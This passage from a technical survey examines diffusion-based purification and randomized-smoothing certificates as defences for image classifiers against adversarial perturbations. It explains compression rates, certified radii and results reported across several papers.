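On the left, the attacker sees the noise before choosing δ, while on the right the attacker must choose one δ for all possible noise. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation works as well as perturbations tailored to each noise sample.

Liu and colleagues found evidence against such a universal perturbation. They gave the attacker 128 possible sets of noise and computed one perturbation from the average gradient over all of them. It raised the classifier's loss much less than a perturbation made for a single known set. Their attack took only one gradient step, so a more thorough search might do better.

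For an attacker with one attempt, the purifier's true robustness therefore lies between an upper limit of 41.02% and a lower limit estimated at 16.80%. Accuracy fell from 47.27% to 41.02% when Liu and colleagues strengthened their ordinary attack to 200 steps and 20 noise samples. The lower figure comes from an attack with known noise, and a better attack of that kind could reduce it further. It is a forecast of how the defence would perform in use only if the attacker can learn or predict the random seed.

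Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences against white-box attacks should avoid randomness where possible. They report that randomness makes deployed defences less secure than deterministic versions and harder to evaluate, and that a truly robust defence loses nothing by becoming deterministic. By that standard, a diffusion purifier is only partly robust. The objection is strongest when attackers can retry, since each new submission gives them another draw of the noise.

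Hidden randomness helps against an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot predict the noise, but much less against one who can keep trying, so whether it counts as protection depends on the application. Liu and colleagues added an extra random correction to DiffPure's sampler, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

### Compression with the noise held fixed

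The purifier gives some protection even when the noise is known. Under the same attack, the classifier's accuracy is 17% to 24% with the purifier and about zero without it. Liu and Wei attribute the difference to compression, meaning that the purifier moves similar inputs closer together.

Liu and Wei started with a ball of small random perturbations of radius 1.00 around a clean image. When the purifier's noise varied from run to run, purification expanded the ball to a radius of 3.28. When the noise was fixed, the ball shrank to a radius of 0.24 around the purified version of the clean image, which they call the anchor point. The anchor point is some distance from the original image, but with fixed noise, the perturbations have little effect on the output.

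The compression rate measures this shrinkage. For a purifier f_ξ with fixed noise ξ, a clean image x_0 and a perturbation δ, it is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\delta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

A lower rate means stronger compression. Liu and Wei estimate the rate by averaging over small random perturbations, which avoids computing gradients. The estimate hardly changed with the size of the perturbation. It was 0.230 for random noise of up to 2/255 and 0.239 for noise of up to 16/255.

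They then compared the compression rate with accuracy under PGD with known noise, for three purifiers and five purification steps:

| Step t* | Rate, DDPM | Rate, reverse-only | Rate, DDIM | Accuracy (%), DDPM | Accuracy (%), reverse-only | Accuracy (%), DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.461 | 0.641 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.499 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.248 | 0.364 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
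| 100 | 0.231 | 0.195 | 0.281 | 23.7 | 34.9 | 10.9 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.241 | 35.3 | 43.0 | 15.6 |

All fifteen results lie close to one S-shaped curve of accuracy against rate. For example, the DDPM at step 150 and the reverse-only purifier at step 100 both have rates of about 0.20 and accuracies of about 35%. Accuracy is close to zero until the rate drops to around 0.3 and then rises steeply.

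The curve's shape comes from the classifier. Each image has a distance to error, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. Liu and Wei estimated this distance by trying perturbations of different sizes on the classifier alone. The distances followed a bell curve, plus a group at zero for images that the classifier already got wrong. A purifier with a compression rate of 0.231 turns an attack of 8/255 into a change of about 1.8/255 around the anchor point. The classifier still labels the image correctly if the image's distance to error is larger than that change.

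Robust accuracy is then the share of images whose distance exceeds the size of the compressed attack. As compression gets stronger, this share rises slowly, then quickly as the compressed attack passes through the middle of the bell curve, and levels off at the clean accuracy.

This reasoning can predict a purifier's robustness without an attack on it. At step 100, the predicted and measured accuracies were 26.0% and 23.7% for the DDPM, 40.9% and 34.9% for the reverse-only purifier, and 10.6% and 10.9% for DDIM. The ImageNet prediction looks less accurate. Liu and Wei predict 42.2% for a DDPM purifier, but their fixed-noise BPDA attack had already reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same purifier to 29.5%. The purifier's clean accuracy was about five points lower in that test, which explains only part of the difference.

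The predictions may be too high partly because the compression rate is an average over random directions, while an attacker can choose a direction that the purifier compresses less. Compression also helps only if the anchor point keeps the right label. For example, a purifier that returned the same grey square for every input would have a perfect compression rate of zero but would leave the classifier with no useful accuracy.

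### Why the reverse process compresses

Gaussian data show where the compression comes from. Suppose that images vary along one direction with mean μ and variance v. The score in that direction is −(x−μ)/v, and a small step of size h along it moves x to x − h(x−μ)/v. Two inputs that were a distance δ apart are then

$$\left(1-\frac{h}{v}\right)\delta$$

apart. The step compresses strongly where the data vary little and weakly where they vary a lot.

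The effect of the whole purifier also has a simple form. With Gaussian data, every reverse step is linear, so fixed noise adds the same offset to both outputs and cancels from their difference. What remains is the response of the average plausible original, which Tweedie's formula gives as μ + (y−μ)v/(v+σ²) for an input y with noise level σ. The random sampler therefore has a compression rate of

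$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{random}}=\frac{v}{v+\sigma_{t^*}^2},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{deterministic}}=\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+\sigma_{t^*}^2}}.$$

The second formula holds for the probability flow ODE, which stretches or shrinks the noisy distribution, with standard deviation √(v+σ²), to fit the data distribution, with standard deviation √v. Both formulas assume very small steps. At step 100 of the linear schedule, with pixels in [-1,1], they give:

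| Standard deviation of the data | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The square root of a number between zero and one is larger than the number itself, so the deterministic sampler always compresses less. This matches the measured rates, which are higher for DDIM than for the DDPM at every step. The formula does not explain why the reverse-only purifier compresses most. Its network was trained on noisy images but receives one without added noise, so it may be removing real detail as if it were noise.

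Natural images vary a lot in relatively few directions. Liu and Wei cite estimates of about 30 such dimensions for CIFAR-100 and 45 for ImageNet. They call these directions on-manifold and the rest off-manifold, and conclude that purification removes off-manifold perturbations and largely preserves on-manifold ones. A purifier that perfectly preserved about 160 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions (5%) and erased the others would have a compression rate of 0.231. An attacker who knows the noise used in purification can concentrate the perturbation on the directions that purification preserves.

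For real images, the divergence of the score takes the place of the variances. The divergence ∇·s adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own coordinate, and it is negative where the score's arrows converge. In one reverse step with fixed noise, a small random perturbation changes in length by a factor of about

$$\mathrm{CR}_t\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(1+\frac{\beta_t}{d}\,\nabla\cdot s(x_t)\right),$$

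where d is the number of colour values. The fraction in front enlarges the perturbation slightly, by about β_t/2, so the step compresses only if the average divergence per value is below −1/2. That is easy to satisfy in directions where clean images hardly vary. At step 100, nearly all the variance there is noise, with a value of 0.103, so the score has a slope of about −9.7 and one step shrinks a perturbation by about 2%. When Liu and Wei followed a random perturbation through the reversal, compression was strong at first and then weakened, because more and more of what was left lay in the preserved directions.

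The forward process contributes very little of this shrinkage. When the same noise is added to both images, it cancels from their difference and leaves √ᾱ_t δ. At step 100, √ᾱ_t is √0.897, or 0.947, so an attack of 8/255 shrinks only to about 7.6/255. (Liu and Wei give the factor as about 0.90, which is ᾱ_100 without the square root.) The reverse process must shrink the difference by a further factor of about four to reach the DDPM's overall rate of 0.231.

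### Realistic outputs and robustness

An image's natural appearance might explain robustness if its closeness to the original does not. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Keep It Real* with image compressors, which encode a picture in fewer bits and then reconstruct it. One of them, a neural network called CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. At high realism, it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, even where this differs from the original.

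CRDR was placed in front of an ImageNet classifier, and the whole system was attacked with 400 steps of PGD, using exact gradients and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Accuracy was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. CRDR is deterministic, so randomness cannot explain the difference. The classifier's loss was also about equally irregular around attacked images at both settings, which suggests that higher realism had not simply made the gradients less useful to the attack.

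Part of high realism's advantage came from better accuracy on clean images, which rose from 46.14% to 62.02%. Relative to clean accuracy, the system still kept more of its correct answers under attack with high realism (31%) than with low realism (17%). Robustness was modest in both settings. With only ten attack steps, the high-realism setting had appeared more robust, at 36.10% accuracy, and the full attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 6.46%. Placing CRDR in front of 11 leading adversarially trained classifiers lowered accuracy for all of them.

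These results are compatible with the finding that FID does not track a diffusion purifier's robustness. Realistic outputs resemble the images the classifier was trained on, which helps it label the anchor point correctly, but they do not guarantee strong compression around that point. Räber and colleagues did not measure compression rates, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. They also left out diffusion-based compressors because of the computation required, so whether greater realism would make a diffusion purifier harder to attack remains untested.

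## Certified robustness from a diffusion denoiser

Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images with a proof, to a stated statistical confidence, that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. A better attack therefore cannot lower it, though it can lower robust accuracy measured under attack, as happened with DiffPure. Randomized smoothing can provide these proofs for a diffusion denoiser and classifier, treating the two together as a black box. In this section, radii are ℓ2 distances, and radii and noise levels are for pixels in [0,1] unless stated otherwise.

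### Randomized smoothing

Take any classifier f and build a new classifier g from it. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)=c\big].$$

Suppose that f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

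$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. If only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The proof bounds the worst case for f. When an attacker moves the input x by δ, its noisy copies shift by δ too. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, the one whose probability falls most under this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other f with the same p_A does at least as well. The flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond R, so p_A alone cannot justify a larger radius.

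Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) to be at least 2, so f must label at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly. With σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p_A) only has to be at least 1, which takes 84.1% of copies. More noise lowers the required accuracy but makes each copy harder to classify.

The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or a random function. A poor denoiser inside f lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false. The theorems behind DiffPure are weaker in this respect because they barely address attacks that exploit errors in the score network.

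### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure relies on sampling. It uses a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, to choose a candidate label. It then uses a much larger second batch to compute a lower confidence bound on that label's probability, which replaces p_A. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The confidence level is usually 99.9% for each image.

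Suppose f labels 9,900 of 10,000 copies correctly at σ = 0.25. The lower bound is about 98.7%, so the certified radius is 0.55, compared with the 0.58 that the observed share of 99% would give.

The number of copies sampled also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if f labels every copy correctly, 10,000 copies are only enough to establish that p_A is at least 99.93%, which gives R = 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is 3.8σ. A classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 would need about 218,000 copies, all labelled correctly, to reach a radius of 1.0.

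### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed an alternative called denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as f. With their custom denoiser, this method certified only 33% at the same radius.

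A DDPM suits this role because its training task is to remove Gaussian noise at many levels, and the theorem requires exactly this kind of noise. Kyungmin Lee tried the combination in 2021 and reached 41%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, repeated it with stronger published models and no further training. For each noisy copy, their method works as follows:

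1. Find the step t* at which (1 − ᾱ_{t*})/ᾱ_{t*} equals σ², with σ on the diffusion model's pixel scale.
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √ᾱ_{t*}.
3. Call the noise predictor once and compute the denoised estimate x̂_0.
4. Classify x̂_0.

The noise level that Yoon and colleagues used, σ = 0.25 (0.5 on the model's [-1,1] scale), corresponds to about step 145 of the linear schedule or step 290 of a 1,000-step cosine schedule. The other two standard levels, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, correspond to about steps 258 and 397 of the linear schedule. All three are noisier than DiffPure's usual step 100 on CIFAR-10.

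On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier that scores 88.6% on clean images. They certified 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each, and obtained these certified accuracies in per cent:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
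| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. At radius 3.0, the method reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best classifier trained specifically for smoothing. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model generates content from the wrong class. Sampling also makes radius 3.0 hard to certify, because it limits the certifiable radius to 3.2 when σ = 1.0.

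Papers usually quote the best certified accuracy at each radius, here 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. These figures come from three different classifiers. A defender who chooses the one with the best result at radius 3.0 gets only 60.0% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies per image, the best certified accuracies were 76.7%, 63.0%, 45.3% and 32.1% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Training the classifier briefly on denoised images raised them to 79.3%, 65.5%, 48.7% and 35.5%. This classifier had also been trained on a much larger set of photographs, but the extra data was not essential, since a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 76.7%, 63.8%, 49.5% and 36.4% after the same brief training on denoised images.

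Certification is slow. One CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes on one A100 graphics card, at the reported rate of 825 copies per second, and the full test set of 10,000 images takes about two weeks. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, perhaps 10 to 100.

### Why one call beat the full reversal

For smoothing, Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when images were denoised in a single call to the diffusion model than over many steps. DiffPure, by contrast, runs the whole random reverse process, and generated images look much better after many steps than after one.

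They argue that a random reversal destroys information. The first call to the denoiser already receives all the information the noisy image contains about the original, and each later step adds fresh noise. At σ = 1.0, one call returned blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while the full reversal returned sharp pictures that sometimes showed a different object. This fits the theory of the denoised estimate, since one call approximates the average of the plausible originals and a full reversal samples one of them.

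*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1.0, the share of images with a correct certificate of any size was 62.0% with one call to the denoiser and 57.6% with a random reversal in several steps. At σ = 1.5, the reversal did slightly better, with 40.0% against 38.4%. Both differences are small for a sample of this size.

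The randomness seems to be more of a problem than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that makes 35 network calls, and measured how often a classifier was right on single denoised CIFAR-10 images:

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | One call | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide ResNet | Deterministic, 35 calls | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
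| Vision transformer | One call | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision transformer | Deterministic, 35 calls | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

The Wide ResNet gained much more than the transformer, probably because the transformer's broader training already helped it cope with blurry images. In DiffPure, fresh noise in the reversal made gradient attacks harder. That doesn't improve a certificate, so for certification the noise only harms the image.

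Carlini and colleagues also tested why a diffusion model works better than a denoiser built for one noise level, by training seven models on different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, classification accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full diffusion range. Training on other noise levels evidently helps even when the defence uses only one. The exception was σ = 1.0, where training on the full range gave 44.8% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for training on noise levels up to 1.0.

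### Repeating the denoiser or the classifier

DensePure, the method of Xiao and colleagues, keeps the reversal random and runs it 40 times on each noisy copy, with a different seed and ten steps each time, then takes a majority vote. That vote counts as a single output of f, so the smoothing theorem still applies.

Voting can enlarge the radius considerably. Suppose there are only two labels and each reversal of any noisy copy leads to the right one 70% of the time. With one reversal per copy, p_A is 0.7 and the radius is 0.52σ. A vote over 40 reversals is right more than 99% of the time, which gives a radius of over 2.3σ. As with majority voting on DiffPure, the gain disappears for copies on which most reversals give the wrong label. Shpilevskiy and colleagues saw both effects at σ = 1.5, where DensePure's certified accuracy rose from 40.0% with one vote to 45.6% with five, while its clean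 accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.2%.

On 500 ImageNet images, DensePure certified 77.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.6% at radius 1.5, compared with 74.0% and 47.0% for the one-call method. Without voting, extra reverse steps lowered certified accuracy, which supports the argument against using a single random reversal.

DensePure is very slow because it makes 400 network calls for every noisy copy. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) timed the one-call method on an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies and found that denoising took 553 seconds and classification took 11. At that speed, DensePure would need about 61 hours per image. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a faster setting with two steps and ten votes.

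DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy of the input once, adds several samples of lighter noise to the result, and averages the classifier's confidence over these versions. This takes less compute than repeating the denoising. The classifier must be trained to handle noise, because the lighter noise would make an ordinary classifier less accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that this method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%, close to DensePure's 54.6%. Placing a diffusion model in front of a noise-trained classifier without adding the lighter noise brought no such gain.

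### Choosing the noise for each image

Using a single σ for every image is a compromise, because some images keep their label under heavy noise and could have a large certificate, while others become unrecognisable and need light noise. If σ is instead chosen for each image, an attacker could exploit a careless rule by altering the image until the rule gives a different noise level.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses a cascade that starts at the largest noise level σ and accepts the answer if one label has a probability above one half. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ. Suppose the cascade rejects σ = 1.0 and answers "dog" at σ = 0.5. An attacker can succeed either by changing the answer at σ = 0.5 or by pushing a wrong label above one half at σ = 1.0. If "cat" has a probability of at most 30% at σ = 1.0, pushing it above one half requires changing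 the input by at least 0.52. The certified radius is the smaller of this distance and the radius certified at σ = 0.5.

The diffusion model makes the cascade practical because one network handles every noise level. Jeong and Shin also retrained the model to give varied outputs when it could not recover the right class, because a confident error at a large σ stops the cascade too early. Compared with using σ = 1.0 alone, the cascade and retraining together raised clean certified accuracy on ImageNet from 30.6% to 72.5%, and accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

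Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, train a second network to predict the best σ for each image, and smooth that network too. The first certificate shows that the chosen σ stays the same within some distance of the image, and the second shows that the label stays the same within some distance. The overall radius is again the smaller of the two distances. The certificates' error probabilities add up, so each uses half of the allowed 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, certification took 22.58 seconds per image instead of 14.07.

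On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% of images at radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, while the cascade certified 55.8%, 41.0%, 30.8% and 25.2%. Sun and colleagues also ran the one-call method with noise fixed at σ = 0.5. It did better than the adaptive method at the first three radii, certifying 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but the adaptive method could also certify some images at radius 2.0.

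Shpilevskiy and colleagues adapt the reversal itself, starting from pure noise and shifting the denoised estimate slightly towards the input at each step. Each shift reveals some information about the input, which the noise in that step partly hides. They track the total revealed with differential privacy, a mathematical theory for limiting how much an input can influence a random output. They stop shifting the estimate when the total equals what one noisy copy of the input at the chosen σ would reveal, so the usual radius formula applies.

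With five votes, this method correctly certified 46.8% of images at σ = 1.5, compared with 38.4% for the one-call method and 45.6% for DensePure with five votes. The lead over DensePure is well within the margin of error for 250 images. These percentages include certificates of any radius, so they do not show how many images had a useful one.

### The mismatch between denoised and natural images

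Even a good denoiser returns images that differ from the classifier's training images, especially under heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues reduced the effect of this mismatch by training the classifier on images that had random noise added and were then denoised. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train the classifier on harder cases in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*.

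This method draws random noise for a training image, then changes the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising. It then trains the classifier on the resulting image with its correct label. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attack acts on the noise. The diffusion model stays fixed, and certification uses ordinary Gaussian noise.

The next table gives the published ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius.

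| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| One call, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 500 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| One call, rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| One call, classifier trained on random noise | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
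| One call, classifier trained on hard cases | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The last three rows use the same smaller classifier, so they are the fairest comparison of what the training adds. The gain over random noise is one to seven points at these radii. Each figure comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is up to five points. The one-call method's results at radius 0.5 vary by 12 points between studies, partly because the studies use different classifiers, so small differences between papers mean little.

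On ImageNet, DensePure's 2022 results at radii 0.5 and 1.0 are still higher than those of the 2025 methods described here. The clearest recent progress is at larger radii on CIFAR-10, where Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 54.6% of 500 images at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. The best earlier denoiser-free methods in their comparison certified 51.9% and 39.6%. At radius 0.25, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6%, well below the 79.3% that Carlini and colleagues obtained with a much larger classifier.

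### Cheaper certificates

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics card, even without a diffusion model. It trains a network to predict the probabilities that sampling would give, then calibrates the predictions once so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation, with marginal guarantees, which limit the error rate across all inputs rather than the probability of error for each input, as ordinary smoothing does.

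*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. With one type of noise, it certifies 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, where the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. This result is not comparable with the ℓ2 results above, because the ℓ1 distance is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance and a limit of 0.5 therefore permits fewer attacks.

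### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every change to the image with an ℓ2 length below the radius, even if the attacker knows all the weights and has unlimited computing power. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

The certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same within a given radius of the input, but that label may be wrong. On a test set, researchers know the true labels, so they can count only the certificates whose label is correct. In use, a certificate around a suspicious input guarantees that the classifier would give the clean original the same label, provided that the attacker's change was smaller than the radius.

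The proof also concerns the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. A real system votes over a limited number and can abstain when the result is too close, which keeps the chance of disagreeing with the ideal vote below a chosen level. That limit holds only if the noise is fresh and the attacker cannot predict it. The certificate does not extend to DiffPure, which classifies a single purified image.

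The guarantee does not cover larger changes or changes of other kinds. Slightly shifting or tinting a picture can produce a large ℓ2 distance, and so can an ordinary ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ attack can reach 1.74 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 at 4/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet picture. A certificate of radius 0.5 protects against ℓ∞ changes of only up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3/255 on ImageNet.

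### Whether the radii are large enough to matter

One objection to these certificates is that they cover only tiny changes. Shpilevskiy and colleagues themselves write that smoothing can certify only against small attacks and that it lowers ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of length 1.0 can move one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. People would still recognise almost any picture after such a change.

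But small changes are enough to defeat an undefended classifier. Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attacks of length 0.5. Their method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at this radius, which rules out attacks on those images that would otherwise nearly always succeed. The certified radius is a lower limit on robustness, since real networks are rarely as vulnerable as the worst-case classifier in the proof.

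Cohen and colleagues add that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so the certified radius can grow with resolution. But the radius is still far too small to cover attacks that a person could see, so the objection is correct for an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign. A change of half the brightness range across a 50-by-50-pixel patch has an ℓ2 length of about 43, more than ten times the largest radius in any of these tests.

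## Modified purifiers, and purifiers for speech, web pages and other inputs

DiffPure is slow, and better attacks have lowered its measured robustness. Researchers have tried to improve it by steering the reverse process, changing the noise, retraining the network and making fewer network calls. Unless stated otherwise, the image results below are for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with pixel values scaled to [0,1].

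Four of the modifications have results under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random runs. The gradients were not exact in every test:

| Method | What it changes | Robust accuracy without → with the change (%) | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | Steers the reversal towards the input | 38.4 → 24.1 | Surrogate process |
| Gradual schedule | Purifies eight times, lightly at first | 46.8 → 55.8 | Surrogate process |
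| NADD | Adds far more noise, then corrects the image | 46.8 → 59.5 | Exact for NADD, surrogate for the baseline |
| ADBM | Retrains the network on attacked images | 42.2 → 47.7 | Exact |

Lee and Kim measured GDMP and their own gradual schedule. The figures for NADD and ADBM come from their developers, and the ADBM test used a larger classifier.

### Steering the reversal towards the input

GDMP, a purifier from 2022, is designed to preserve the content of the picture. At each reverse step, it measures the distance between the current image and the input, then moves the image slightly to reduce that distance. *NADD* explains that if the input is adversarial, GDMP can pull the image so close to it that it rebuilds the perturbation.

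Lee and Kim tested GDMP with two measures of distance and with no guidance at all. The table shows accuracies in per cent:

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance improved clean accuracy but removed much of the robustness. Almost none of this loss showed up under the BPDA attack, which does not account for how the purifier responds to the input. Li and colleagues also found GDMP far less robust than plain DiffPure when they used exact gradients.

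### Changing the amount of noise

In the gradual schedule, Lee and Kim purify each image eight times in a row. They noise it to step 30 in the first four passes, step 50 in the next two and step 125 in the last two. They then combine the predictions from ten such runs, which takes 4,700 network calls per image.

Several passes might help because their compression rates, each v/(v+σ²) for Gaussian data, multiply. With pixels in [-1,1], the eight passes shrink a difference to 6% of its original size in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.34, while a single pass with the same total noise variance (to about step 190) leaves 20%. In a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the figures are 64% and 68%. Repeated passes therefore remove more of a perturbation where images vary little, with a small extra loss where they vary a lot.

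Clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 38.7% to 42.2%. The best adversarially trained model in the comparison reached 39.1%. On CIFAR-10, the gradual schedule still trailed adversarial training by about ten points.

These gains may be overstated. When the defence used three or five passes, attacks that simulated only two or three did the most damage. An attack that follows the defence more closely should do better, so the gradients through the longer chains were probably poor. Attacks using exact gradients might remove part of the improvement.

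NADD uses much more noise. It takes a CIFAR-10 image to σ = 16 with pixels in [-1,1], equivalent to about step 740 of the linear schedule, where only 0.4% of the image's variance is left. An ordinary reversal from there would return a different picture. During the early reverse steps, NADD therefore pulls the image towards a target made by adding a small random shift to the input. The shift has a minimum and a maximum length, so the target lies in a ring around the input. The pull stops once the noise has fallen to about σ = 0.585.

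*NADD* reports that robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull continued to the end, because the model reconstructed the perturbation. The best maximum shifts had a length between 0.4 and 1.0, while a full 8/255 attack has a length of 1.74 with pixels in [0,1] and twice that in [-1,1]. The target therefore still contains most of the attack, and the purifier must remove it mainly after the pull stops. The remaining reversal starts at the equivalent of about step 170, so NADD is more like DiffPure than its heavy initial noise would imply. However, heavier initial noise did improve robustness in the tests.

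The claimed ImageNet record is less convincing. *NADD* compares its 44.23% under AutoAttack with the gradual schedule's 42.15% under PGD, which is usually the stronger attack on purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD, a gap much larger than its two-point lead on ImageNet.

Heavy noise damages clean images, so other methods try to add only as much as each image or region needs. SSNI estimates a noise level for each image. DiffCAP adds noise until the image's embedding, a vector that summarises its content, satisfies a stopping rule. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) uses more noise in the regions where a recognition network is most active. These methods carry the risk that an attacker can influence their estimate of how much noise to add. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the published accuracies of all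 three to within sampling error, then tested them on web pages.

### Training on attacked images

An attack on a noised image acts as a shift in the noise, but standard DDPM training does not teach the network to predict that shift. ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model of Li and colleagues, adds this to the training. For a clean image x_0 with an adversarial perturbation δ, it trains on

$$x_t^{\mathrm{b}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+c_t\,\delta,\qquad c_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_{t^*}^2},$$

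with the loss

$$\Big\|\epsilon+\frac{c_t\,\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\mathrm{b}},t)\Big\|^2.$$

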